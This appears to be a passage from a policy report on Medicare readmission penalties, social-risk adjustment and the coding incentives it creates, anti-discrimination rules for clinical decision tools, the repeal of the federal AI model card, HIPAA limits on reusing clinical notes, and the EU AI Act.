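In *Adjusting for social risk factors impacts performance and penalties*, Joynt Maddox, Reidhead and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of adjustment using claims for 2,952,605 people with traditional Medicare who had a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between December 2012 and November 2015. Higher readmission rates were associated with poverty, disability, housing instability, living in a disadvantaged neighborhood, and being treated at a hospital that draws its patients from such neighborhoods.

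| Condition | Ratio, safety-net hospitals | Ratio, most affluent hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.020 | 0.986 | 0.034 |
| Pneumonia | 1.031 | 0.984 | 0.047 |
| Heart failure | 1.037 | 0.977 | 0.060 |

Adding the social factors halved these differences. Over half of the safety-net hospitals would have had smaller penalties, and between 4% and 7.5% would have gone from a penalty to none. Together, the safety-net hospitals would have paid $17 million less.

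This is strong evidence that adjustment changes which hospitals lose money, but it doesn't show that poverty causes half of the gap. One of the factors described each hospital's patients as a whole, so adjusting for it could also have removed differences in care, as in the example of hospital X. The remaining half could come from hardships that claims don't record or from worse care. The data also predate the peer groups, which already give safety-net hospitals some relief.

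Peer grouping seems the better compromise for now. It changes only the standard that sets the penalty, not the hospital's ratio, so a high readmission rate at a hospital with many poor patients stays visible. CMS could also publish each hospital's readmission rate for poor patients separately.

### What facts from notes would add, and how a hospital could inflate them

CMS calculates the readmission ratios from claims, so a fact in a clinical note would count only if the hospital turned it into a Z code. Extracting these facts from notes makes that coding much easier. Using the codes would identify patients like Mr. R., whom dual eligibility misses. It would also reward hospitals for closing their documentation gaps, since a hospital would look worse if it left a hardship unrecorded.

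It would also reward hospitals for recording hardships that don't exist. Suppose Medicare adjusted for unstable housing and expected 25% of patients with a code for it to be readmitted, and 15% of the others. The table divides the invented hospital's 1,552 readmissions by the expected number.

| Patients coded as unstably housed | Number | Expected readmissions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is unstably housed | 520 | 1,552 | 1.00 |
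| Extraction findings that staff have checked | 243 | 1,524 | 1.02 |
| All extraction findings, unchecked | 437 | 1,544 | 1.01 |
| Unchecked findings plus 1,000 patients with any mention of money trouble | 1,437 | 1,644 | 0.94 |

The hospital could lower its ratio from 1.02 to 0.94 without helping anyone. Even without fraud, skipping the check improves its ratio slightly. A hospital whose social workers write long notes would also appear to have poorer patients than one whose staff write little.

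Something similar has happened with diagnoses. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) studied a change in billing standards that let hospitals list more diagnoses per claim around the time the penalty program began. Patients appeared sicker in the claims, so risk-adjusted readmission rates fell. Accounting for the change removed 48% of the apparent decline for the conditions in the program.

Medicare could limit inflated coding by checking a sample of codes against patient interviews, or by using only data that hospitals don't produce. Neighborhood statistics qualify but reveal little about an individual patient. Dual eligibility mostly qualifies too, and if a hospital tries to raise its share of dually eligible patients by helping people enroll in Medicaid, those patients benefit.

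### Section 1557 and clinical decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every American hospital. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* defines as any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decision-making. This includes a readmission score that helps staff plan a discharge, but probably not a finance office's forecast of penalties.

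The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of these tools. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. These last two duties took effect on May 1, 2025.

On a plain reading, they would apply to versions of the invented hospital's model as follows:

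| Version | Does it use a protected trait? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| LACE plus housing and transportation | No | Only the general ban applies |
| The same, plus age and trouble with daily activities | Yes: age, and arguably disability | The hospital must also work to reduce the risk |
| A model that reads whole notes | Yes, since notes state age, sex and often race | The hospital must also work to reduce the risk |
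| Any version with a lower cutoff for one race | Yes, in how staff use the score | Probably breaks the general ban |

The rule therefore gives a hospital no specific duty to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination when it adds unstable housing to its model, because unstable housing doesn't measure race. Yet in the invented hospital, the model with housing added misses 48% of the unstably housed patients who return in group B and 38% in group A. Only the general ban could apply, and that depends on whether an unintended difference counts as discrimination.

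KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 rule in which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped using disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A policy has a disparate impact when it unintentionally harms one group more than others. Section 1557 relies on Title VI for race, color and national origin, but on other laws for sex, age and disability. HHS is therefore probably less likely now to act against a hospital over an unintended racial gap.

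The decision-tool regulation was still in the federal code in July 2026. In October 2026, HHS cited it as a reason another set of AI rules was unnecessary, which suggests that the department still considered it in force. A hospital should keep its audit by group whether or not the regulation is in force, because a record of errors found and fixed is the best evidence of reasonable efforts.

### The end of the federal model card

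Those other AI rules concerned electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies this software, and hospitals rely on the certification to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply as part of a certified product. ONC called these facts source attributes, and many people call the full set a model card.

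HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists "use of social determinants of health data" among the details the rule required developers to disclose about a predictive tool, along with its training data, intended use, testing and maintenance. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to cover a readmission score. But the duty applied to developers of certified software, so a hospital that built its own model did not have to make these disclosures.

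In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, including the one that contains the model card. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) objected, comparing the card to a nutrition label. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 criteria. The rule still ends the model card. It was published on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, 2026.

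Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarizes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. The post agrees that few clinicians read the cards but argues that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and check software. That objection seems right. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's device reviews, so the anti-discrimination rule is often the only remaining federal safeguard.

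Hospitals can still require the same facts in their purchase contracts. They should also ask for more, because the card would not have covered the most important questions about social data.

| Fact on the model card | What the invented hospital should also ask |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool uses social data | Which factors, and do they come from codes, notes or addresses? What does the tool do with "unspecified"? |
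| Training data | Do they include notes that staff wrote after discharge? |
| Performance in testing | What share of returning patients does it miss in each group, at our cutoff? |
| Maintenance | Will the vendor warn us before it changes the language model? |

A hospital that builds its own model should write down the same answers. Nonalgorithmic also shows why records of staff overrides matter, with an example from Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Without a record of both figures, nobody would have known that reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's refusals.

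### Privacy law and the reuse of notes

Under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, a hospital may use its own records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. Operations include coordinating care and improving quality, so reading Mr. R.'s notes to decide whether he needs a home nurse is generally allowed. Several limits still matter for a model built on notes:

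- **Minimum necessary.** Outside treatment, staff may use only the information that the task requires. A database of four social factors with their supporting quotations is easier to defend than a second copy of every note.
- **Vendors.** If an outside company runs the language model, the hospital needs a contract that binds the company to HIPAA's protections.
- **Research.** A hospital that wants to publish general findings needs the patients' authorization, a waiver from a review board, or data stripped of identifying details.
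- **Specially protected records.** Notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main chart, and records from substance use treatment programs, have stricter rules. The hospital should filter them out before extraction unless it has the required permission.

HIPAA usually stops protecting information once it reaches an organization the law doesn't cover. If the hospital tells a housing charity about Mr. R.'s eviction, HIPAA won't prevent the charity from sharing it, so even with his permission the hospital should send only what the charity needs. Gleeson (2026) reported in *Policy Brief* that HHS issued a new final HIPAA rule in November 2026, so hospitals should check these points against the new rule.

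### The contrast with the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases a developer's duties on a system's purpose, not on whether it comes with certified record software. A system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety review, if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care, or if it sorts emergency patients by priority. A readmission score that guides an individual patient's care would probably fall into the first category, while a forecast of how many beds a ward needs probably would not.

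Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and, where appropriate, tell hospitals how well the system performs for particular groups. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. After December 28, hospitals in the United States will have to negotiate for much of this information.

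The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for duties on high-risk uses such as eligibility decisions, and August 2027 for duties on medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.
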